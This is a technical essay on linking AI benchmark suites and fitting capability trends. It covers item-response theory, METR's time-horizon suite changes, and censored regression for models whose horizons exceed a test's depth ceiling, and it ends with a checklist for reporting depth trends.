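BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks that its makers chose in 2022 because language models had not yet beaten the average human rater on them. By 2024, leading models scored above 90%. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind released *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, which replaces each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Many of the new tasks kept the old names, including Web of Lies, Boolean Expressions and Word Sorting. The best general-purpose model in their tests averaged 9.8% on the new set, and the best reasoning model averaged 44.8%.

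Someone who matched results by task name would wrongly conclude that language models had suddenly become much worse at reasoning. The method of averaging also changed. The 9.8% and 44.8% are harmonic means, which low scores on some tasks pull down sharply. If a model scored 90% on half of the tasks and 5% on the other half, its ordinary average would be 47.5% and its harmonic mean 9.5%.

LiveBench replaces some of its questions in dated releases and introduces harder versions of tasks over time. Its Web of Lies is a harder version of the BIG-Bench Hard task, with extra deductions and red herrings, and the name now covers at least three different puzzles. A score recorded only as "Web of Lies, 85%" is therefore unusable unless the record also includes the suite, the release and the way the average was calculated.

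### Rerunning old models and keeping old problems

The most direct solution is to run the old models on the new suite. This needs no statistical assumptions, but it only works for models that are still available. The software that feeds problems to the model, the prompt and the token limit may also have changed since the original run. Rerunning some of the old problems at the same time shows whether the old scores still hold.

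The second method is to keep some of the old problems, called anchor items, in the new suite. If a new model gets 80% of the anchor items and 40% of the new problems right, the new problems are harder for it, and the gap gives an estimate of how much harder. Examination boards do this when they reuse a few questions from one year to the next.

Good anchor items are unedited and moderately difficult for the models that connect the two suites. Leaked anchor items are particularly harmful. If new models recall them, the rest of the new suite looks harder by comparison than it is, and any later model tested only on the new suite is placed too high on the joined scale. Problem generators mostly avoid this because they can produce fresh anchor problems at the old settings. This is a strong reason to keep the old depth levels when adding deeper ones.

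Models can serve as anchors too. If two suites share no problems but several models have been tested on both, those models' scores can help put both suites on one scale.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item-response theory, which comes from educational testing, turns these connections into a single scale. Each model gets an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

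$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The slope *a* measures how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from those just above. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model two units above solves it 88% of the time. Fitting means finding the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed results. The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so the analyst has to choose both.

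The same formula can treat a whole suite as one item. Here is an invented example with a slope of 1.

| Model | Old suite, % correct | New suite, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 27 | – |
| Shared model A | 50 | 12 |
| Shared model B | 73 | 27 |
| Newest model | – | 73 |

If the old suite's difficulty is set to 0, model A has an ability of 0 and model B an ability of 1. On the new suite, A's 12% puts it two units below the suite's difficulty, and B's 27% puts it one unit below. Both results give the new suite a difficulty of 2. The oldest model has an ability of −1. The newest is one unit above the new suite's difficulty, so its ability is 3. These two models were never tested on the same suite, but the method puts them four units apart and predicts that the newest would score about 95% on the old suite.

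Now suppose the two shared models are much stronger. On an old suite of 200 problems, one gets 198 right and the other gets 200, while on the new suite they score 50% and 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the first model's true accuracy on the old suite runs from about 96.4% to 99.7%, which corresponds to a wide range of abilities, from 3.3 to 5.9. Since the model scored 50% on the new suite, that suite's difficulty could also be anywhere in this range. The second model's perfect score sets no upper limit on its ability. Even if the old suite measured the oldest model precisely and the new suite the newest, the distance between those two models is uncertain by at least 2.6 units.

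The link fails in the same way if the shared models score near 0% on the new suite. Adding problems helps, but an ability estimated from a 99% score is about five times as noisy as one estimated from a 50% score, so it takes about 25 times as many problems to reach the same precision. Wrong answer keys also lower the estimates of strong models. If 1% of the keys are wrong, even a flawless model gets an ability of only 4.6.

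Raw scores need correcting for guessing before they are joined on one scale. For one of its indices, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) subtracts the guessing rate from each raw score, then divides by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. On a true/false test with an error-free answer key, this turns 75% into 50% and 50% into 0%.

### The same model with depth in it

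The logistic curve for estimating a depth horizon is already an item-response model. Written with the horizon *H*, the depth *d* and the slope β, it is

$$\text{accuracy}(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln H - \ln d)}}$$

The logarithm of the horizon replaces ability, and the logarithm of the depth replaces difficulty. The curve therefore assumes that every doubling of depth adds the same amount of difficulty.

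To join two generators, an analyst needs to convert depths on one into depths on the other. Suppose two models tested on both have horizons of 6 and 12 on the old generator and 3 and 6 on the new one. Each new step then counts as two old ones, so a horizon of 24 on the new generator would correspond to 48 on the old one.

If the shared models' horizons on the new generator were 3 and 9, the conversion would be less simple, because a doubling on the old generator would match a tripling on the new one. A new model with a horizon of 27 on the new generator is one tripling above 9, which converts to 24 steps on the old one. Plotting the raw 27 would make growth look faster from then on, even though 27 is close to 24. Checking such a conversion takes at least three shared models, because a straight line fits any two points.

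### One scale for 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies the method to whole benchmarks. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The researchers fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks.

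On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.22 and GPT-5 2.65. The fit does not use release dates, yet the capabilities of the leading models rise at a fairly steady rate. They also correlate with METR's time horizons. A straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, fitted using about 60% of the models that have both, explained 85% of the variation. One unit of capability corresponds to a roughly fortyfold increase in time horizon.

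The newest benchmarks show the weak-link problem in real data. Few models do well on them, so most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the Rosetta Stone paper warns that it probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. Because the paper uses average scores, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would also double its weight without changing the questions.

Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, but gaps between scores can be compared. For example, the next model's lead over GPT-5 can be compared with GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a separate mathematics index, Epoch AI fitted the results on individual questions from several tests, which avoids the weighting problem. This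 method is better for depth tests because each problem has its own label.

All of these scales assume that one number describes a model, which works reasonably well but not perfectly. Claude models do better than the Rosetta Stone fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and some do worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models show the opposite pattern. In Krakauer's data, a single factor explains 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer sees signs of a second factor that separates search-heavy reasoning from recall. However, the later group has only four models, and some of the earlier agreement exists because newer models are better at everything.

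When two suites test different abilities, the link between them depends on which models took both. Suppose the old suite tests knowledge and the new one tests long chains of reasoning. If the shared models are all reasoning models, they will do comparatively well on the new suite, making it look easier than it would if they were ordinary chatbots. Shared models should therefore come from several developers and include more than one type.

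### METR's changes of suite

METR joins suites another way, by labelling every task with the time it takes a human, so a 50-minute task counts the same in any suite. Depth labels are supposed to work this way too. In January 2026, METR replaced its suite, which gave a rare chance to see how consistent an external unit stays when the suite changes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the task suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, with 73 added and 15 removed. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had been timed completing only five of the 31, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. The additional long tasks helped lower the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

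Some of the horizons moved a long way.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Almost all of the new estimates fall inside the old confidence intervals, so no single change is alarming. But the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes progress look faster. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one, although the models and the unit were the same.

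METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty distribution, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how this can happen. With so few tasks covering lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, whichever kind of task is common at a given length strongly influences the results. A depth suite has the same weakness if, say, most of its 16-step problems come from one template.

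The two suites share 155 tasks. METR rewrote the definitions of 40 of these, which leaves 115 that could serve as strict anchor items. Zhao found that the two data releases also share 1,707 runs and are therefore not independent replications. This makes similar results on both suites weaker confirmation than they appear.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. For its long-run trend line, METR combined the old estimates for those three with the new estimates for later models, without adjustment. Nobody can tell whether the three models' horizons would have fallen on the new suite, as GPT-4's did, without running them on it. If they would have, the joined line starts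 too high and is too shallow.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, and sensibly did extra runs to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. With the new system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this is noise, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old system. Three models tested on the new suite had nearly the same horizons under both systems, so the tasks account for more of the shift than the software does.

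In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated already in March, when the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's newer evaluations that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.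 A reviewer's rating of a design can't be plotted directly on the old curve, which is based on whether models pass tasks of known length.

Human time may not remain the common unit either. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicts that many possible replacements for time horizons won't be measured in hours. If so, the only way to join them to the existing series will be through models tested on both, and METR will have to choose those models while they are still available.

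### A stretch where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Their main statistical model estimates each task's difficulty from the runs of all the AIs that attempted it. It then fits a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, to convert human time into expected difficulty. Related tasks share an adjustment because they tend to be hard or easy together.

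The fitted curve rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat and a longer horizon means little improvement. To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their model did better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

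The model estimates an ability as well as a horizon for each AI. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of ability even where they are inaccurate about task length in minutes.

Two of their checks also apply to depth. The first, which they call predictiveness, is whether the label predicts success at all. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 4 steps and a newer one a horizon of 8, but the newer model scores only 55% at depth 4, where the older one scores 50%. The horizon has doubled, but performance has barely improved because depth hardly affects difficulty in that range. The second check, comparability, is whether the same multiple of depth means the same improvement everywhere on the scale. If going from 4 to 8 steps is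 a small gain and going from 16 to 32 is a large one, equal distances on the trend chart don't represent equal progress.

Both checks need repeating whenever a suite grows. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours to follow the pattern of shorter ones. The same caution applies when a generator that previously made problems of at most 32 steps starts making 128-step problems.

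### Can steps in two logics share a unit?

An analyst could join results from different test suites by comparing how models perform on them. If 12 steps in one logic are as hard as 5 in another for every model, the analyst can treat them as equivalent at that point, even if the steps involve different work, and build up a conversion depth by depth. The strong correlations between very different benchmarks make this plausible. Another method is to rewrite both sets of problems in one set of inference rules and count steps under those rules. Juran and colleagues' audit suggests that the result wouldn't depend too heavily on the rules chosen, since fusing pairs of steps barely changed how problems ranked by the depth of their shallowest proof.

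The argument against putting different test suites on one scale is that the conversion between them has to be the same for all models, and training can change it. Before Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Knights and Knaves, those puzzles were harder for it than ZebraLogic. Afterwards they were much easier than ZebraLogic, so no single conversion between the two tests fits both versions of the model.

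The rate also has to hold at every depth. In the ScaleLogic experiments, doubling the depth took a much larger increase in training with the richest logic than with if-then rules alone. Training effort differs from difficulty for a finished model, but doubling the depth probably adds different amounts of difficulty in the two logics.

The time humans take on a task has similar limits as a measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it predicts AI success poorly on video tasks. Holmes and Schmitt treat their time horizons on mathematical puzzles as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the choice of human baseline and the family of tasks. Lewis objects to the whole enterprise and argues that every available measure is only related to capability and may give a distorted picture of it.

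The sceptics are right that there is no universal step, but a trend only needs a conversion between suites that holds for the models being plotted, over the depths where they cross 50%. Results from models that were run on more than one suite can be used to test whether such a conversion exists.

The conversion between two test suites has to be fairly accurate, because an error in it shifts only the models measured on one suite. If the conversion is off by a factor of two, the trend across both suites gains or loses one doubling purely because of the error. An error in the unit of measurement distorts the trend less, because it shifts old and new models together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in METR's human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 while changing the growth rate by less than 10%.

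Suppose three shared models, from different developers and with mid-range scores on both suites, give exchange rates of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3 old steps per new step. The spread is about a third of a doubling, which is tolerable in a trend that covers five or six doublings, and the analyst can include it in the margin of error. If the rates were 1, 2 and 5, the spread would be more than two doublings, and the two suites would need separate trend lines, each measured in that suite's own steps.

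## Fitting the trend when some models are off the scale

Once every horizon is in the same unit, an analyst can fit a line to the logarithm of horizon against release date. If the test has a low depth ceiling, it gives only a lower bound on the newest models' horizons, and the slope depends heavily on how the analyst treats those bounds.

### Five generations and a test that stops at 20

Suppose a developer releases five models at equal intervals, each with twice the depth horizon of the one before. Each model's accuracy decays geometrically with depth, and the only available test stops at depth 20.

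| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Accuracy at depth 20, % | 6 | 25 | 50 | 71 | 84 |
| Horizon on this test | 5 | 10 | 20 | above 20 | above 20 |

The third model crosses 50% exactly at the ceiling, so its 20 is a real measurement. The last two horizons are right-censored.

The easiest treatment is to enter 20 for both models. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of 5, 10, 20, 20 and 20 then rises by half a doubling per generation, half the true rate. The fit explains 78% of the variation, so it doesn't look obviously wrong. But it predicts a horizon of 37 steps for a sixth generation, when the true figure would be 160.

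Dropping the last two models gives the right slope in this example, but only because growth happened to stay steady. The test stops at 20, so it can't detect growth slowing down or speeding up above that. It would have given the same three measurements and two bounds if the last two models' true horizons had been 25 and 31, or 80 and 320.

Dropping models also biases the slope when models of the same generation differ in strength. Suppose the developer also released a small version of the fourth model, with a horizon of 15. The analyst would keep the small version, because it is weak enough for the test to measure, and drop the stronger one. The slope would fall to 0.58 doublings per generation, whereas a test deep enough to measure all six models would give 0.89.

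### Censored regression

Censored regression keeps the last two models and uses only what the test established about them, that their horizons are above 20. It chooses the line that makes the whole record most likely:

$$L = \prod_{\text{measured}} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - a - b\,t_i}{\sigma}\right) \times \prod_{\text{censored}} \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i - a - b\,t_i}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

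Here *y* is the base-2 logarithm of a measured horizon, *c* is the base-2 logarithm of a ceiling, *t* is the generation or release date, and σ is how far models typically scatter around the line. The functions φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. Economists call this version a tobit model.

A measured model pulls the fitted line towards its own horizon. A censored model contributes to the likelihood the probability, given the line, that its horizon is above the ceiling. For example, take a generation 5 model censored at 20 steps, with a scatter of half a doubling around the line. If the line passes through 10 steps at generation 5, the model has only a 2% chance of exceeding the ceiling, so that line fits poorly. The chance is almost 100% whether the line passes through 80 steps or 800. The censored model is therefore evidence against slow growth,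 but it doesn't limit how fast growth could be.

The next table uses a scatter, σ, of half a doubling for all three treatments. The analyst would normally estimate σ from the data, but the three measured points lie exactly on a line, so the estimate would shrink to zero.

| Treatment of the last two models | Doublings per generation | 95% interval | Forecast for generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the ceiling | 0.50 | 0.19–0.81 | 37 |
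| Drop them | 1.00 | 0.31–1.69 | 160 |
| Censored regression | 1.02 | 0.47–1.70 | about 170 |

Entering the ceiling score for the off-scale models gives the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true rate. Including the two models through censored regression, rather than dropping them, narrows the interval modestly, raising the lower limit from 0.31 to 0.47 and leaving the upper limit almost unchanged. In the example with the small fourth-generation model, censored regression gives 0.67, which is closer to 0.89 than the estimate from dropping models but still too low.

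The same method can handle models that are too weak for the test. If a very old model fails most problems even at depth 1, we know only that its horizon is below 1, and its term in the likelihood is Φ instead of 1 − Φ.

The likelihood assumes that growth follows a straight line on the logarithmic scale, which the bounds can't confirm. It also assumes that the scatter is normal and equally wide in every generation, and that models are independent, although several models from one developer probably share strengths and weaknesses. Finally, it assumes that the reason for the censoring carries no extra information about the horizon. This would be false if an evaluator ran out of money sooner on models that write long answers, and those models also reasoned most deeply. A low ceiling would then indicate a high horizon, which the likelihood doesn't account for.

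The bound also has to be right. A model that solves 55 of 100 problems at depth 20 could easily have a true accuracy below 50% there. A horizon near 20 with a wide margin of error describes such a model better than "above 20" does.

### Using the score at the ceiling

The fourth and fifth models score 71% and 84% at depth 20, but labeling both "above 20" discards that difference. An analyst can use it by fitting the accuracy curves and the trend together, from the individual right and wrong answers. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis of METR's results, does this for time horizons by fitting an item-response model and the growth of ability over time in the same step.

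However, the result depends on the shape of the curve. With geometric decay, scores of 71% and 84% at depth 20 imply horizons of 40 and 80. With a logistic curve of slope 4, which roughly fitted the ProLong results, the same scores imply horizons of about 25 and 30, and the trend falls to 0.65 doublings per generation. The first two models can help show which curve is more plausible, because the test covers depths above and below the point where they score 50%, but the later models may not follow the same curve.

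Nguyen and Fithian suggest a plot that avoids extrapolating horizons. They fix several task lengths and plot the estimated chance of success at each one against release date. For depth, the plot would have one line for accuracy at depth 5, another for depth 10 and so on. In the example, the line for depth 20 would climb from 6% to 84% and show that the last two models were still improving. The plot wouldn't give a doubling time, but it would need only depths that the evaluator had tested.

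### How other faults change the slope

The table below assumes a test deep enough to measure all five models, to show each fault separately. The leakage row uses the formula for recalled answers from the section on leaked test items, with the recalled share rising from 0% to 40% in steps of 10 percentage points.

| Fault | Apparent horizons | Doublings per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 1.00 |
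| Leakage that grows with each generation | 5, 12, 28, 72, 207 | 1.34 |
| Every label is twice the true depth | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 1.00 |
| Every label is two steps too high | 7, 12, 22, 42, 82 | 0.89 |
| Labels are correct up to 10, then 25%, 50% and 100% too high at 20, 40 and 80 | 5, 10, 25, 60, 160 | 1.26 |

An error in the depth labels does not change the slope only if it is the same percentage at every depth. Two extra steps add 40% to a depth of 5 but only 2.5% to a depth of 80, so they raise the early horizons most and flatten the trend.

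One fault can also mask another. If the leaky test stopped at depth 20 and the analyst entered 20 for each of the last three models, the slope would be 0.48. That is lower than the 0.50 without leakage, because recalled answers would raise the third model's depth above 20 as well.

Time horizons show the same difference between level and slope. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a tenfold error in every measurement would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about two years, because METR then estimated a doubling time of seven months and a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the shift would be one year.

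Errors that differ between weak and strong models are more serious. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep (METR, 2026). Noise in the task lengths probably also makes it too steep, since METR found that this noise had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

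### METR's doubling times

METR has the longest series of this kind, although it is measured in human time. METR has published several doubling times, which vary with the models included as well as the tasks.

| Task suite | Models released since | Doubling time in days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 | 2019 | 196 | 162–223 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with old estimates for the earliest models | 2019 | 197 | – |
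| Time Horizon 1 | 2023 | 165 | 129–211 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 | 131 | 107–161 |
| Time Horizon 1 | 2024 | 109 | – |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 | 89 | – |
| November 2026 update | – | about 110 (3.6 months) | – |

The starting year affects the doubling time more than the change of suite does. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a third on either suite, while switching to the newer suite shortens it by about a fifth for the same starting year. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time is almost the same on both suites, even though recent growth is much faster on the newer one.

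The newer suite's estimate for models since 2023 is inside the older suite's confidence interval, but METR cautions that the interval assumes an entirely new set of tasks, and the newer suite includes some of the older tasks. The two fits also use slightly different sets of models.

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, between the two figures from Time Horizon 1.1. The task sets agree less well on the horizons themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to roughly 70 hours by November, but the update's estimates for the best public models are up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length.

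The February estimate fell in the range where the old suite is unreliable. Its confidence interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the new rate. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the February result she raised her guess to over 100 hours, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The new suite's 27 hours is closer to her first forecast, though the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

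*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates and that few of its tasks require judgment. METR's Matt Putz calls such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". When models had to design AI evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That shows improvement, but two ratings on such a scale can't give a doubling time.

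### How robust the doubling time is

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data without that assumption, allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no human had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3.

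The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easier ones. Strong models' horizons would then be too low by a larger factor than weak models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate. Depth measurements would have a similar bias if errors in the depth labels grew with depth.

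The choice of tasks can change the result much more. In 2025, METR found a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with seven months on its own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates, which may explain part of the difference. METR later compared several domains and warned that the result for any single benchmark is noisy, although the benchmarks together pointed to a similar trend.

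Forecasts are even less robust. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, if growth is exponential. But it finds that three other shapes fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about as well, including one that accelerates and one that levels off. The exponential curve reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and an accelerating quadratic curve reaches it in November 2027. The gap grows to more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. Identifying the right shape would be even harder with a depth series of five models, two of them censored.

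### Accelerations, new suites and reasoning models

Changing the test suite can make growth appear to accelerate. In the five-generation example, suppose the last two models were tested on a new suite, and converting their results to the old scale doubled their horizons by mistake. The horizons would be 5, 10, 20, 80 and 160, and a single line would give 1.3 doublings per generation. Growth is one doubling per generation within each suite, but the conversion error adds another doubling where the suites change. Fitting a separate line to each suite would reveal the error if each had enough models.

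The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is another natural place to look for a break in the trend. Epoch AI looked for one in four measures: its general capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. It repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to only the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months.

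Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall, with a jump between them and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for acceleration than for a sudden break.

A change of suite can't easily explain the result for time horizons, because Epoch AI used Time Horizon 1.1, and METR had run models from before and after the break on that suite. The cause is harder to identify because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time as models began writing out long reasoning. Release dates alone can't separate the effects of these three changes.

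WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setup that recent training may not have targeted. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Programs can also check answers to deduction puzzles, so a similar acceleration in reasoning depth would be unsurprising, but it might reflect training on puzzle generators as much as better reasoning in general.

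The most useful extra data for a depth trend would come from models that can run with or without written reasoning. Testing the same model both ways on the same problems shows how much of a jump in measured depth comes from the reasoning mode. The analyst can then fit a separate line for each mode instead of one line that switches between them.

### Is there such a series for depth?

No comparable series seems to exist for deductive depth. ProLong has problems that are deep enough, but its published results cover only models from 2026. Older tests such as ProofWriter have results from several generations of models, but the strong recent ones score at or near the maximum.

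GSM-Infinite, the generator of school maths problems, comes closest, though it measures the number of operations rather than the depth of a deduction. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, fell below 50% accuracy at 18 operations, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, did so at 100. Those two points would give a doubling every 3.3 months. But DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is an ordinary chatbot, so the figure may combine a one-off jump with steady growth, and eight months of releases is too short a period to separate the two.

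### A reporting checklist

A published depth trend should include enough detail for someone else to refit it.

- **Models:** Give each model's exact version and release date, the date of the test, the thinking budget, the token limit and any tools. Say whether the trend includes every release or only those that set a record, and choose the rule before fitting.
- **Depth:** State the inference rules used to count steps, the depth ceiling, and how often the shortest proof is shallower than the label. Report that check separately for the deepest problems.
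- **Horizons:** Give each measured horizon with its confidence interval. For a censored model, give the bound, the accuracy at the ceiling and the number of problems there.
- **Fit:** Say how many horizons are measured and how many are censored. Report the slope from censored regression next to the slope from the measured models alone, with the assumed or estimated scatter.
- **Sensitivity:** Repeat the fit with a different starting year, with a different accuracy curve, and without the newest model. Publish the results even if they disagree.
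- **Leakage:** For each generation, compare accuracy on published problems with accuracy on fresh ones at the same depth. If possible, include results from a private generator.
- **Changes of suite:** Mark each change on the plot, name the models that took both suites, and give the spread in their conversion rates.
- **Acceleration:** Compare a single line with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and judge both by how well they predict later releases. If there are too few models for this comparison, don't report an acceleration.
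- **Data:** Release the prompts, seeds, code and every scored response, including refusals and truncated answers. If the problems must stay private, release the results for each problem with its depth.
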